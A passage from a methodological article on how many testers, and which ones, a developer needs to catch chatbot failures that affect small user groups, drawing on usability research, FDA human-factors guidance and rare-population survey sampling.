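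All of these bounds concern a failure that the developer named in advance. For failures that nobody thought of, *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes estimating the chance that the next report describes something new by dividing the number of defects that appear in exactly one report by the total number of reports. A panel that is still turning up one-off defects has probably not seen them all. If testers filed 100 reports and six defects came up once each, the estimated chance would be 6%.

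The "upper bound" in the title holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% against a true value of 27.7%, but it fell below the true value in nearly half the runs. The estimate also applies only to the kind of people who filed the reports. If a panel includes no one from a small group, the estimate could reach zero while every failure that affects only that group remains undiscovered.

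### Estimating the rate takes about ten times as many testers

A developer who has seen a failure once knows that it exists, but not whether it affects 3% of the group or 30%. Engineers who test fingerprint readers and other biometric devices use a "rule of 30" to decide how large a test must be to estimate an error rate. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, credit the rule to the speech researcher George Doddington. Under this rule, once a test has produced 30 errors, engineers can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. For example, if a test produces 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials, the observed rate is 1% and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%.

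The 30% is relative to the failure rate. In the example, at a 10% failure rate, it would take 300 group members to produce 30 expected failures, and the true rate could then be placed between about 7% and 13%. A random panel would need 15,000 testers to include that many group members. Estimating the rate takes ten times as many testers as detecting a failure because it requires 30 expected failures instead of three.

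A rougher estimate takes far fewer testers. By Mansfield and Wayman's figures, a margin of 50% takes 11 errors and a margin of 10% takes about 260, which in the example means 110 and 2,600 group members. The 50% margin is probably enough for a company deciding whether to delay a release. Iyer warns against applying the rule by testing until 30 errors appear, since nobody would then know in advance how large the test will be. The right order is to guess the rate, divide 30 by it, and recruit that many people.

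### Covering several groups

Most developers will have more than one group on their list. Suppose each group has its own failure, at a within-group rate of 10%, and the developer recruits 29 members of each group. The panel then has a 95% chance of catching each failure, but the chance of catching all of them shrinks with every group added. To keep that overall chance at 95%, the developer must recruit more members of each group as the number of groups grows.

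| Number of groups | Chance of catching every failure with 29 members each | Members per group for a 95% chance of catching every failure | Total panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 29 | 29 |
| 3 | 87% | 39 | 117 |
| 5 | 79% | 44 | 220 |
| 10 | 62% | 51 | 510 |
| 20 | 38% | 57 | 1,140 |

The total number of testers needed grows slightly faster than the number of groups. A tester who belongs to two groups can count towards both if the session is long enough for them to try the tasks that matter for each.

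Medical device makers already recruit by group. The US Food and Drug Administration requires at least 15 testers from each distinct user group in the final usability test, according to *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*, a presentation by Israelski, a human factors specialist at the drug maker AbbVie. Fifteen testers have a 79% chance of catching a failure that affects 10% of their group. With three groups of 15, the chance of catching such a failure in every group is only 50%.

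A company needs the larger panels in the table if it wants to announce that no group on the list faces a failure rate of 10%, because that claim depends on the overall chance. If it instead decides group by group whether the chatbot is ready, 29 members from each group are enough to give every group the same protection.

When testers in several groups see no failures, it is too pessimistic to plan as if every group's failure rate were at its upper bound. If 29 testers in each of three groups see no failures, the upper bound for each group is 9.8%. But if all three rates were that high, the chance of seeing no failures in any group would have been 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same criticism of the rule of three, that combining several of its bounds gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

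A random panel needs to grow by a smaller proportion, because the same testers cover all the groups. Going from one group of 2% to ten separate ones raises the random panel from 1,497 to about 2,640 testers, and the targeted panel from 29 to 510. The targeted panel is still far smaller, but its advantage shrinks as more groups are added. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) examines when the advantage runs out for self-driving cars, comparing tests divided equally among types of driving situation with driving many miles. If all the failures lie in one type of situation, equal division is better when that type is rare on the road. It is worse when that type is common and there are many others, because most of the tests then go to harmless situations.

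An equal split over *k* groups gives each group 1/k of the testers, while a random panel gives it a fraction *g*. For the chatbot, the split therefore helps a 2% group as long as the list has fewer than 50 groups. With 145 testers and five groups, the company has a 95% chance of catching the eating-disorder failure, compared with 25% for a random panel of the same size. Crossing every attribute with every other can easily produce more than 50 groups, and random sampling would then serve the 2% group better.

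### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that every session is an independent trial. This assumption fails when testers all type the same scripted question. If the chatbot gives the same answer every time, 29 such testers have run roughly one trial, and their chance of finding a 10% failure is closer to 10% than to 95%. Repeated sessions by one person are not independent either. When an expert attacks a model by adjusting each prompt to the last reply, Kaur counts a hundred prompts as one trial and says a second trial means starting again with a different person.

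Members of a group do not all face the same risk, but this does not affect the calculation if the company draws its testers at random from the group and gives each one session. The chance that a randomly drawn member meets the failure is then the group's average rate. If the people who volunteer differ from those who do not, the testers' average rate may differ from the group's. For example, if the 29 testers had all been well for years and met the failure at a rate of 2%, their chance of seeing it at least once would be 44%. Mansfield and Wayman caution that volunteers for biometric tests may under-represent people with unusual features or physical disabilities, and that beyond some point such bias outweighs the benefit of adding testers.

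Failures also differ in how often they occur, and a calculation based on their average rate overestimates how many a panel will find. Suppose one failure affects 19% of the group and another affects 1%. Their average is 10%, and at that rate the formula gives 29 testers a 95% chance of detection. The panel would almost certainly catch the first failure but would have only a 25% chance of catching the second, so on average it would find 63% of the failures. MeasuringU reports that the formula can overstate how many problems real tests find for reasons like this. It is safer to calculate *n* from the rate of the rarest failure that the developer is unwilling to miss.

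Finally, *p* is specific to a set of users and tasks. In *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, Sauro advises restarting the count whenever either changes. With a chatbot, the model can change too. If the company updates it after the first fifteen testers have found no failure, those sessions tested a version the company no longer plans to release, and the fourteen sessions still to come have a 77% chance of revealing a failure that affects 10% of the group.

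## What usability research found about five, fifteen and more testers

Usability researchers have disagreed since the early 1990s about how many people must try a product to reveal most of its problems. Both sides mostly use the detection formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. They use it to predict the fraction of a design's problems that a test will reveal, not the chance of catching one particular failure. The two numbers differ when some problems are easier to run into than others or affect only certain users. Researchers call this variation heterogeneity, and much of the dispute is about how much it changes the number of testers needed.

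### Five users and 85% of the problems

In 1992, the usability researcher Virzi found that the formula matched the rate at which real tests turned up new problems. A year later, Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer compared several projects and found that one user revealed 31% of the problems on average. Five users should then reveal 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. In *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (2000), Nielsen rounded this to 85% and advised companies to stop at five users.

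On Nielsen's curve, finding nearly all the problems takes at least 15 users. Nielsen argued that a company that can afford 15 should run three rounds of five and redesign the product after each round, because only another test will show whether a fix failed or created a new problem. By Nielsen's arithmetic, about 2% of the original problems remain after the second round. *Sample Size in Usability Studies* (Schmettow, 2012) supports the concern about fixes, citing research by John and Marks showing that they are often ineffective and may introduce new problems.

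The plan works less well for problems that few testers meet. A failure that affects 10% of testers has a 41% chance of appearing in a round of five and a 79% chance of appearing in at least one of three such rounds. For a failure that affects 1% of testers, the chances are 5% and 14%.

Several researchers soon reported tests in which five users fell far short. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2013) report in *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption* that Spool and Schroeder (2001) had 49 people try four websites and needed considerably more than five to find 85% of the problems. A 2007 study by Lindgaard and Chattratichart found only 35% of the problems. In *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, Woolrych and Cockton (2001) found that the formula held for their data if they only counted problems, but that it could have badly misled them about how frequent and severe the problems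 were, even with almost twice as many users as it called for.

*Beyond the five-user assumption* (Faulkner, 2003) measured how much a test's findings depend on which users happen to take part. Faulkner tested 60 users, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of them at random to see what each set would have found. The table shows the results for 100 sets of each size, as reprinted in the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016).

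| Users in the set | Problems found by the worst set | Problems found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

According to Faulkner's abstract, the worst set of ten users found 80% of the problems. The average for five users almost exactly matches Nielsen's 85%, so the experiment supports the rule as a statement about averages. But a company runs its test once and cannot tell whether its five users found 99% of the problems or 55%.

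The percentages also cover only problems that at least one of the 60 users met. The example company's failure affects 0.2% of all users, so the chance that at least one of 60 random users would meet it is 11%. If none did, the failure would not be listed, and a set of five users could still find 99% of the listed problems.

People kept using the rule despite these objections. Borsci and colleagues found that, of 50 works from 2001 to 2009 that cited Nielsen and Landauer, 31 had simply adopted the five-user assumption, often after acknowledging its limits. In fields other than human-computer interaction, such as healthcare and car design, nine of 11 works had adopted it.

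### Problems that only one group can meet

Nielsen limited the rule to comparable users who use a site in fairly similar ways. For a site with very different users, such as children and parents, he recommended testing three or four people from each group if there are two groups, and three from each if there are more. He reasoned that many problems affect everyone, so the groups' findings will overlap.

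In 2001, Caulton proposed a model that shows the drawback of this advice. It separates shared problems, which users in several groups can encounter, from unique problems, which only one group can encounter. In a panel that mixes the groups, unique problems look rarer than they are among the people they affect. The table applies the model to problems that each have a 31% rate among the users who can encounter them.

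| Share of users who can meet the problem | Chance that five random users reveal it | Random users needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 5 |
| 50% | 57% | 10 |
| 10% | 15% | 52 |
| 2% | 3% | 259 |

Five users from the affected group would reveal each of these problems 84% of the time. Nielsen's three per group would reveal a problem unique to that group 67% of the time, while a panel of nine from three groups would reveal a shared problem 96% of the time. The overlap between groups therefore helps only with shared problems, which the panel was already likely to find. A developer worried about small groups would do better to recruit fewer testers from the general public and keep the number from each small group high.

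The example company's failure is harder to find than any of these, because it affects 10% of the group rather than 31%. Three testers with an eating disorder would reveal it 27% of the time.

Caulton's model could also explain why studies disagree about whether severe problems are easier to find. Virzi found that they were, which would mean that a small panel misses mostly trivial problems. James Lewis found no link between severity and ease of detection. If some severe problems affect only one group, they will look rare in a mixed panel, which may hide the link.

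### Seventeen users in four countries

Law and Hvannberg (2004), in *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests*, looked for this effect in a real test. People in Iceland, Slovenia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom used a website for exchanging teaching materials, each working through ten tasks in their own language while thinking aloud. The 17 users with complete data encountered 88 problems, not counting those caused by poor translation.

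Forty-one of these problems affected only one user each, and another 21 affected only two. Even among the 23 problems that Law and Hvannberg rated severe, five affected only one user. They estimated that a panel of five would have found 68% of the severe problems. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the 17 users met every severe problem there was.

Law and Hvannberg then compared two discovery rates for each language group. One is the average user's share of the problems that the group found, and the other is that user's share of the problems that all the groups found together.

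| Language group | Users | Share of the group's own problems | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 40% | 8% |
| German | 7 | 25% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 4 | 34% | 11% |
| Slovenian | 3 | 56% | 12% |

The rate for English speakers is five times higher within the group, mostly because of the size of the groups, so the difference is weak evidence that each group meets its own problems. A group's list includes only problems that at least one member met, so the average user in a group of three must have found at least a third of the list, even if no two users met the same problem. In a group of seven, the minimum is 14%. A developer who tests three people from a small group, each of whom met 40% of the group's known failures, has therefore learned very little about how many failures remain.

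The number of problems confined to one language group is more informative. Of the 88 problems, 55 affected only one group, but 41 of those affected a single user and so cannot show a difference between groups. The other 14 each affected two or more users from the same group. If language made no difference, chance would have produced about eight such problems, allowing for German speakers meeting more problems each. The excess is weak evidence that some problems depended on the group. It could also have come from the observers, because a different local tester ran the sessions at each site and translated what the users said.

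Users' level of experience also seemed to matter, as well as their language. Five of the severe problems affected only experienced users and another five affected only novices, so a company that had balanced its panel by language alone could have missed either set.

### How many problems remain unseen

In 2010, Hwang and Salvendy reviewed published studies and concluded that ten users, give or take two, find 80% of the problems. Schmettow objected that their method treats the problems a study found as the only ones there were, and all problems as equally easy to find. To show how much these assumptions matter, Schmettow analysed Law and Hvannberg's data, one of the datasets in the review, in three ways.

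| Model | Problems still unseen after 17 users | Users needed to find 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All problems equally visible | 8 | 11 |
| Equally visible, with a correction for unseen problems | 20 | 16 |
| Visibility varies between problems | 74 | 56 |

The first model uses the number of sightings to estimate *p*, the average chance that a user meets a given problem. With 17 users and 88 problems, there were 1,496 possible sightings and 207 actual ones, so *p* is 13.8%. At that rate, all 17 users would miss a given problem only 8% of the time, which implies about eight unseen problems.

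The second model uses the Good-Turing adjustment, which adds one unseen problem to the total for each of the 41 that only one user encountered. The same 207 sightings are then spread over 129 problems, and *p* falls to 9.4%.

The third model gives each problem its own *p*. It assumes the log-odds of meeting a problem follow a bell curve, and it estimates the centre and width of that curve from the problems users met. On the fitted curve, about 4% of users meet the median problem. A problem one standard deviation easier to find affects about 17% of users, and one a standard deviation harder affects about 1%. This model fits the data much better than the first, which predicts too few problems that only one user meets and too few that many users meet.

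An average rate is misleading because testers keep finding the same easy problems. Each repeat raises the average *p* and makes the test look more efficient, but reveals no new problems. If the third model is right, Law and Hvannberg's 17 users found only 54% of the problems.

The estimate of 56 users is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 37 to 165, and Schmettow doubts that the model is definitive. Still, even the low end of that range is more than three times the 11 users that the simplest model gives.

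A developer also can't use the models to decide which users to recruit. A problem that 0.6% of a random panel meets might affect every user 0.6% of the time, or it might affect 31% of a group that makes up 2% of users. The pooled counts would look the same in either case. Recruiting from that group would expose the problem quickly in the second case but wouldn't help in the first. To tell the two apart, the developer has to record which groups each tester belongs to and test enough people from each group.

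### Deciding when to stop

If no fixed number works for every test, a developer can use the results to decide when to stop. Lewis suggested estimating *p* and the number of users needed after two users, then revising the estimate after four. Schmettow considers this too early. With an interval of 37 to 165 after 17 users, an estimate based on four is almost useless for planning a budget. Schmettow instead recommends "late control", which means leaving the number open and testing until the estimated share of undiscovered problems falls below a target, such as 20%.

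Late control requires an estimate of how many problems remain. One option is to correct *p* and put it back into the detection formula. Lewis's version averages the Good-Turing adjustment with a second correction for small panels:

adjusted p = ½ × p / (1 + N₁/N) + ½ × (p − 1/n) × (1 − 1/n)

Here *n* is the number of testers, *N* is the number of different problems they found, and *N₁* is the number of problems that only one tester met. The first half of the correction lowers *p* when many problems were met by only one tester. The second half removes the inflation that comes from having few testers. When Law and Hvannberg applied the correction to their three English speakers, the rate fell from 40% to 13%. At the corrected rate, finding 80% of the problems would take 12 testers rather than four.

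Another option is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. Suppose a biologist marks 50 fish in a lake and later catches 40, of which ten are marked. About a quarter of the fish seem to be marked, so the lake probably holds about 200. In a usability test the problems are the fish, and each tester is a new catch. If testers keep meeting the same problems, there are probably few left. A standard version that allows some problems to be harder to find than others estimates the number still unseen as

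f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where *f₁* is the number of problems that exactly one tester met and *f₂* is the number that exactly two met. For Law and Hvannberg's data this gives 41² / (2 × 21), or about 40 unseen problems. The formula is designed to give a minimum, so it is not surprising that the result is below the 74 from Schmettow's third model. Software engineers have checked such methods by planting defects in a program and seeing how well the estimates account for them. Schmettow doubts that this is practical in usability tests. With a chatbot it would be technically easy, since the developer could instruct a test version to give bad answers in certain cases, but it would mean deliberately exposing vulnerable testers to harmful advice.

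All of these estimates depend on deciding when two testers have found the same problem. Suppose the chatbot gives one tester a calorie target and tells another to weigh herself every morning. Counting these as two failures, each seen once, suggests that more remain to be found, while counting them as one failure seen twice makes the list look more complete. The company should decide how broadly to define a failure before it looks at the results.

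Borsci and colleagues combined several estimates into the Grounded Procedure. The developer keeps a table with a row for each tester and a column for each problem, and enters a 1 wherever a tester met a problem. The fraction of problems that only one tester met shows how much the testers disagree. The developer then estimates *p* in several ways, including the raw average and Lewis's correction, and compares the estimates with the value needed to reach the target. With five testers and a target of 80% to 85%, for example, *p* needs to be about 0.30. If the estimates are lower, the developer adds testers and repeats the calculation.

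*How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?* (Borsci, Macredie and colleagues, 2014) applied the procedure to an earlier test of a blood pressure monitor, in which 12 people had found 12 problems. According to the procedure, the manufacturer could have stopped after six people and saved half the cost. Those six had already found all 12 problems. But all 12 testers had used such monitors for more than 11 months, and their average age was 29, so the estimate could not have included a problem that affects only older people or beginners.

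The procedure could also harm small groups. When a new tester finds only problems that nobody else has met, the estimated *p* falls. Borsci and colleagues suggest that the developer may then have chosen an unsuitable tester and might reconsider the selection criteria. That makes sense if the new tester is not a realistic user. But the first person with an eating disorder on a panel may well meet failures that no one else has met, and a company that followed this advice mechanically might stop recruiting people like her. Applying the procedure to each group separately is safer, because it compares a new tester with others in the same situation.

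### A small example

Suppose the example company has tested 50 people, ten of whom have an eating disorder, and wants to continue until it has found an estimated 80% of the failures. The testers have found 25 different failures so far, five of which affected only people with an eating disorder. The table applies the capture-recapture formula to all 25 failures and then to those five.

| | All failures | Failures met only by people with an eating disorder |
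|---|---|---|
| Testers | 50 | 10 |
| Different failures found | 25 | 5 |
| Met by exactly one tester | 4 | 4 |
| Met by exactly two testers | 4 | 1 |
| Estimated number still unseen | 4² / (2 × 4) = 2 | 4² / (2 × 1) = 8 |
| Estimated share found | 25 of 27, or 93% | 5 of 13, or 38% |

All four failures that only one tester met came from the ten people with an eating disorder, and the estimate for that group suggests that eight more, most of its failures, are still unseen. The pooled estimate is only two unseen failures among all users, which would suggest that the company could stop testing. The two estimates contradict each other, because the total should include the group's failures. The pooled estimate is lower because it includes three failures that exactly two testers met and that also affected other users, which makes the whole list look nearly complete.

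The company should therefore recruit more people with an eating disorder instead of more people from the general public. Suppose it adds 19, for a total of 29, and the list of failures specific to the group grows to nine. Two of these affected one tester each and four affected two testers each. The estimated number still unseen is 2² / (2 × 4), or 0.5, so the company has found about 95% and can stop.

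With numbers this small, one sighting can change the estimates a lot. If a second tester among the first ten had met one of the four one-off failures, the estimated number of unseen failures would have dropped from eight to about two, and the estimated share found would have risen from 38% to 69%. The company should not use a high estimated share to justify testing fewer people than planned, because after ten of the planned 29 group members, the chance of having seen a failure that affects 10% of the group is only 65%. A stopping rule is most useful for deciding whether to test more people than planned.

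### The FDA's minimum of 15 per group

For medical devices, the FDA gives a minimum of 15 testers per distinct user group and notes that some types of device may need more. Its guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may justify another approach, although Israelski's presentation describes the minimum as a requirement.

The FDA considers two populations distinct if they do different tasks with a device or if their characteristics are likely to affect how they use it. Examples are children and adults, or health professionals and lay users. The FDA tells manufacturers to focus on differences that could affect use, such as age, literacy, impairments and occupation. It also wants testers to include people whose illness limits what they can do, such as people with diabetes, who may have damaged eyesight or nerves that can make a glucose meter harder to use. By this standard, people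 with an eating disorder would be a distinct population for the example company's chatbot, because the same diet advice affects them differently.

The number 15 comes from Faulkner's experiment, in which the worst set of 15 users still found 90% of the known problems. The FDA notes that published sample-size estimates assume that the chance of meeting a problem is known, fixed and the same for every participant, and that problems are independent of each other. It acknowledges that "none of these assumptions reflects the real world" and calls 15 a "practical minimum". All 60 of Faulkner's users tested the same software, so the percentages may not carry over to an infusion pump, let alone a chatbot.

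Borsci and colleagues criticised the minimum, which was already in the 2011 draft of the guidance. They argued that setting any fixed number without checking how much the testers are finding repeats the mistake of the five-user rule. Fifteen people could be far too few for a complicated device and a waste of money for a simple one. They also noted that other researchers could not examine Faulkner's raw data. They suggested that manufacturers start with 15 people per group, estimate *p*, and then decide whether to add more.

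The FDA's best defence is that it wants manufacturers to use these tests to find out why people make mistakes and fix the design, not to measure failure rates. Observers therefore also record close calls, in which a user makes a mistake but corrects it in time, and interview every participant afterwards. Recording close calls can make a small panel much more likely to reveal a problem. Suppose 5% of users make a dangerous mistake and another 15% have a close call. Fifteen testers have a 54% chance of including someone from the first group, but a 96% chance of including someone from either group. According to Israelski, studies with the statistical power of clinical trials would need hundreds or thousands of people, while testing 45 to 90 people and interviewing them thoroughly has a decent chance of revealing critical errors.

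A chatbot developer could use part of this method by having reviewers look for answers that were only slightly wrong, such as a diet plan that leaves out a calorie target but praises a tester for skipping breakfast. Interviews would be less useful than they are for a pump, because users often don't notice when they get bad advice.

The minimum is still in force. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2026, revising it for the first time since 2016. According to Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, the FDA listed three changes, none of which concerns the number of testers: updated definitions, a shorter section on documentation and the removal of a report template. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA still expects tests with representative users from each distinct population.

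A companion guidance from May 2026 covers what manufacturers must send to the FDA, including when they modify a device. They may submit a written rationale instead of new test results if they have evidence that the existing safeguards still work, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*. At a public meeting on the guidance in July 2026, FDA staff said that a short statement and summary are enough if, for example, a manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects gut lesions but doesn't change the user interface. The same reasoning would be risky for a chatbot, because users interact mostly with its answers, and an update can change what it tells someone with an eating disorder without changing the rest of the interface.

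## Finding and oversampling members of small groups

The example company needs 29 testers who have an eating disorder, and 2% of its users have one. It can find them by screening, which means asking many people a cheap question and inviting only those who belong to the group. To find 29, the company has to ask about 29 / 0.02 = 1,450 people. Suppose a screening question costs one unit and a test session costs 20. The company spends 1,450 units on questions and 29 × 20 = 580 on sessions, or 2,030 in total. A random panel with the same chance of detection takes 1,497 sessions, which cost 29,940 units.

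The table repeats the calculation for other group shares, always with 29 group members and sessions that cost 20 units.

| Group share | People to screen | Total cost with screening | Cost of a random panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 580 | 1,160 | 11,960 |
| 2% | 1,450 | 2,030 | 29,940 |
| 0.15% | 19,333 | 19,913 | 399,420 |
| 0.07% | 41,429 | 42,009 | 855,900 |

Screening is far cheaper in every row, but its own cost grows quickly as the group gets rarer. It takes half the budget for a 5% group and 97% for a 0.15% group, where nearly all the money goes on people who never try the chatbot.

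The 1,450 is also only an average. To have a 95% chance of finding 29 members, the company should be ready to screen about 1,900 people, and more if the group's true share is below 2%. For this reason, Kalton and Anderson (1986) suggest screening in batches in *Sampling Rare Populations*, a review of methods for health surveys. The company sizes the first batch for the highest share it considers plausible and uses the result to size the next. If it thinks the share could be as high as 4%, it starts with 725 people. If 14 of them have an eating disorder, the share is probably closer to 1.9%, and the company should need to screen about 780 more people to find the other 15.

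Online panels have made searching for members of small groups routine. *The Utility of an Online Convenience Panel* describes a 2015 survey on a Google platform in which researchers had to enrol 8,678 people to find 600 gay or bisexual men, about one in 14.

The way a company contacts people can exclude the group it is looking for. Kalton and Anderson cite a telephone survey that under-represented deaf people. A screening form that doesn't work with a screen reader would also under-represent blind users.

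Some groups need no screening because a list of their members already exists. For example, a developer can often tell from account settings who uses its chatbot in a particular language. If a list covers nearly the whole group, the developer can draw its testers from it at random and skip the methods below.

### Screening in two phases

A clinician can diagnose an eating disorder in an interview, which a single question can't do, but interviewing 1,450 people would be very expensive. In two-phase screening, the company first asks everyone the inexpensive question, then interviews only the people whose answers suggest they may belong to the group.

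Kalton and Anderson report two conditions for when it is worth using a cheap check to decide who gets an expensive one, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out in 1977. The expensive check should cost at least six times as much as the cheap one, and preferably 40 times or more. The cheap check must also miss few members of the group. Among the people it screens out, the share who belong to the group should be less than a quarter of the group's share of the population, or under 0.5% for a group that makes up 2% of the population. False alarms matter less, because the expensive check will catch them.

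Suppose the interview costs 40 units, and a question about eating habits flags 90% of people with an eating disorder and 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, it flags 18 of the 20 members and 49 others. The remaining two members make up 0.2% of the 933 people it screens out, so the question meets Deming's condition. To confirm 29 members, the company has to question about 1,610 people and interview 108 of them, which costs about 5,900 units. Interviewing 1,450 people without asking the question first would cost 58,000.

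The members the question misses probably differ from those it finds. They are likely to include people who don't think they have a problem, and who may therefore be less likely to recognise harmful advice. A company can reduce this bias by making the question broader. Kalton and Anderson describe a study of deafness in children that used a looser definition in home hearing tests than in later laboratory tests. If a broader question flagged 98% of people with an eating disorder and 15% of everyone else, the company would need about 246 interviews, and the cost would nearly double to 11,300 units.

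### Sampling more heavily where members are common

Disproportionate sampling means screening a larger fraction of people in the parts of the population where the group is more common. Suppose 5.3% of the company's users subscribe to a dieting newsletter, and 20% of subscribers have an eating disorder, compared with 1% of other users. People with an eating disorder are still 2% of all users, and 53% of them get the newsletter.

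Kalton and Chen, in *Geographic Oversampling for Race/Ethnicity Using Data from the 2010 U.S. Population Census*, give a formula for dividing the screening between such sources. The best fraction of people to screen in each source is proportional to

√( P / (P(c − 1) + 1) )

where *P* is the share of people in the source who belong to the group, and *c* is the cost of a full interview divided by the cost of a screening interview. The bottom of the fraction is the average cost of approaching one person, so the expression under the root is the number of members found per unit of money. The formula assumes that the company wants to estimate an average for the group and that members vary equally in both sources.

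If a session cost the same as a screening question (*c* = 1), the company should screen newsletter subscribers at √(0.20 / 0.01), or 4.5 times, the rate of other users. At *c* = 20, the ratio falls to √((0.20 / 4.8) / (0.01 / 1.19)), or 2.2. Oversampling subscribers saves money on screening but not on sessions, so it helps less when sessions make up more of the total cost.

The benefit also shrinks as *c* rises. Compared with screening everyone at the same rate on the same budget, the best split reduces the variance of the group's estimate by 30% at *c* = 1 but by only 13% at *c* = 20. Variance measures how much an estimate would change from one sample to the next, so lower variance means a more precise estimate.

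Kalton and Chen calculated these reductions for real populations, using the 2010 census to see how strongly ethnic groups cluster in particular city blocks.

| Cost ratio *c* | Black Americans (12.5% of the population) | American Indians and Alaska Natives (0.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.7% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 12.1% | 32.9% |
| 20 | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 3.5% | 21.1% |

The two groups start out almost equal and then diverge because one is much rarer. When a full interview costs as much as 20 screening interviews, the roughly eight screenings needed to find one Black respondent cost less than the interview itself. Finding one American Indian or Alaska Native respondent takes about 110 screenings, so screening still dominates the budget. Disproportionate sampling is therefore most worthwhile for the smallest groups, if the company knows where to find their members.

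Kalton and Anderson add that a source must contain a large part of the group as well as a high concentration of it. In one of their examples, *c* is 1, and members make up 5% of the population and half of the source with the higher concentration. The best split of the sample reduces the variance by 28% if that source contains half the group, and by 90% if it contains the whole group. The information about sources also has to be up to date. Kalton and Chen warn that when people have moved since the last census, oversampling can make the results less precise.

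A company that recruited only from the newsletter would need to screen just 145 people to find 29 members, and its total cost would fall from 2,030 units to 725. But it would exclude the 47% of members who don't get the newsletter. Kalton and Anderson accept this shortcut only when the excluded members are very few and similar to the rest. The similarity is doubtful here, since someone trying to recover from anorexia has good reason to avoid a dieting newsletter.

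A company that doesn't know where members are common can find out while sampling. Using a method that Kalton and Anderson adapt from telephone surveys, it would choose online communities at random, giving larger ones a higher chance, and screen one person in each. It would screen more people in a community only if that first person belonged to the group. *Surveying immigrants without sampling frames* describes adaptive cluster sampling, which moves from each household that includes a member to its neighbours. Mecatti, Sismanidis and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential adaptive strategies for sampling rare clustered populations*, developed a version that can stay within a budget and correct the estimates for the uneven selection. These methods help with groups that cluster, such as speakers of one language, but much less with people who are scattered and keep their condition private.

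### Relatives, lists and friends

In multiplicity sampling, each person answers for relatives or neighbours as well. If every user could report on themselves and three relatives, the company would need to contact about 360 people instead of 1,450. The method requires people to know whether their relatives belong to the group, but many people hide an eating disorder from their family. If relatives knew about only half the cases, the company would need to contact 580 people, and the panel would have too few of the people who hide it best. People with many relatives are also more likely to be selected, so the company has to give their results less weight.

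Kalton and Anderson question whether it is ethical to interview cancer patients after a sibling in another household has identified them. The same objection applies to identifying people with eating disorders this way. An AI company could ask users to pass on an invitation instead of naming anyone, but it would then not know how many people received one. Asking users to name others is better suited to less private characteristics, such as speaking Welsh or using a screen reader.

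Clinics, charities and patient groups often have partial lists of a group's members. A company can combine several of these lists with a screened sample of all users, which covers people who are on no list. For a study of deaf people in Washington in the 1960s, researchers collected names from schools, social agencies and organisations for the deaf, then surveyed 1 in 120 of the general population to check for people they had missed. Someone on two lists has two chances of selection, so the company can give that person's results less weight, or put the lists in a fixed order and count each person only on the first list where they appear.

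Partial lists are convenient but can badly distort a panel. Suppose 15 of the company's 29 testers come from a clinic with 500 patients. About half the panel then represents only those patients, who are all in treatment and make up 0.25% of the 200,000 users with an eating disorder. These testers could still reveal a failure that affects everyone in the group at the same rate, but they would reveal little about one that mostly affects people without a diagnosis.

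Snowballing means asking each member to name others. It requires members to know each other, which is often true of deaf people or a small religious community. Socially isolated members are the least likely to be invited, so snowballing is a poor way to recruit people who depend on a chatbot for company, because isolation may be part of their problem. The company also can't calculate anyone's chance of selection, so it can't correct the bias with weights. Kalton and Anderson consider the method better for exploring a group than for producing statistics about it. It could help the company learn how people with eating disorders phrase their questions, but not what share of them get harmful answers.

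Screening for several groups at once saves more money than most of these techniques. Suppose the company is worried about five groups, each making up 2% of users. The same 1,450 people should include about 29 members of each. If four more questions on the form cost almost nothing, the total is 1,450 + 5 × 580 = 4,350 units, compared with 10,150 for five separate searches. A later review, *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009), lists such multi-purpose surveys among the standard methods, along with panel surveys, which follow the same people over time. A developer could keep a similar pool of willing group members and invite them to test several releases.

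### Dividing a fixed panel among groups

Once a company can find members of a small group, it has to decide how many to include on its panel. Oversampling means giving a group a larger share of the panel than its share of users. On a panel of 400 testers, for example, proportional sampling might include eight people with an eating disorder, who together would have a 57% chance of revealing a failure that affects 10% of the group. An equal split between people with and without an eating disorder would include 200.

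Oversampling makes estimates for the whole population less precise, because it leaves fewer testers to represent the other 98% of users. The design effect measures this loss. It is the factor by which a sampling design multiplies the variance of an estimate, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. For a panel divided among groups, the survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula that is equivalent to

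design effect = n × (W₁²/n₁ + W₂²/n₂ + …)

where *n* is the size of the panel, *n₁* is the number of testers from the first group and *W₁* is that group's share of users. With 200 testers from each side, the design effect is 400 × (0.02²/200 + 0.98²/200), or 1.92. Dividing the 400 testers by 1.92 gives the effective sample size, 208. The population estimate is only as precise as one from a random sample of 208 people.

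Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, describe a compromise, also from Kish, for when group estimates and population estimates are equally important. Each group's number of testers is proportional to

√( W² + 1/H² )

where *H* is the number of groups. In the example, *H* is 2, and the compromise gives 125 places to people with an eating disorder.

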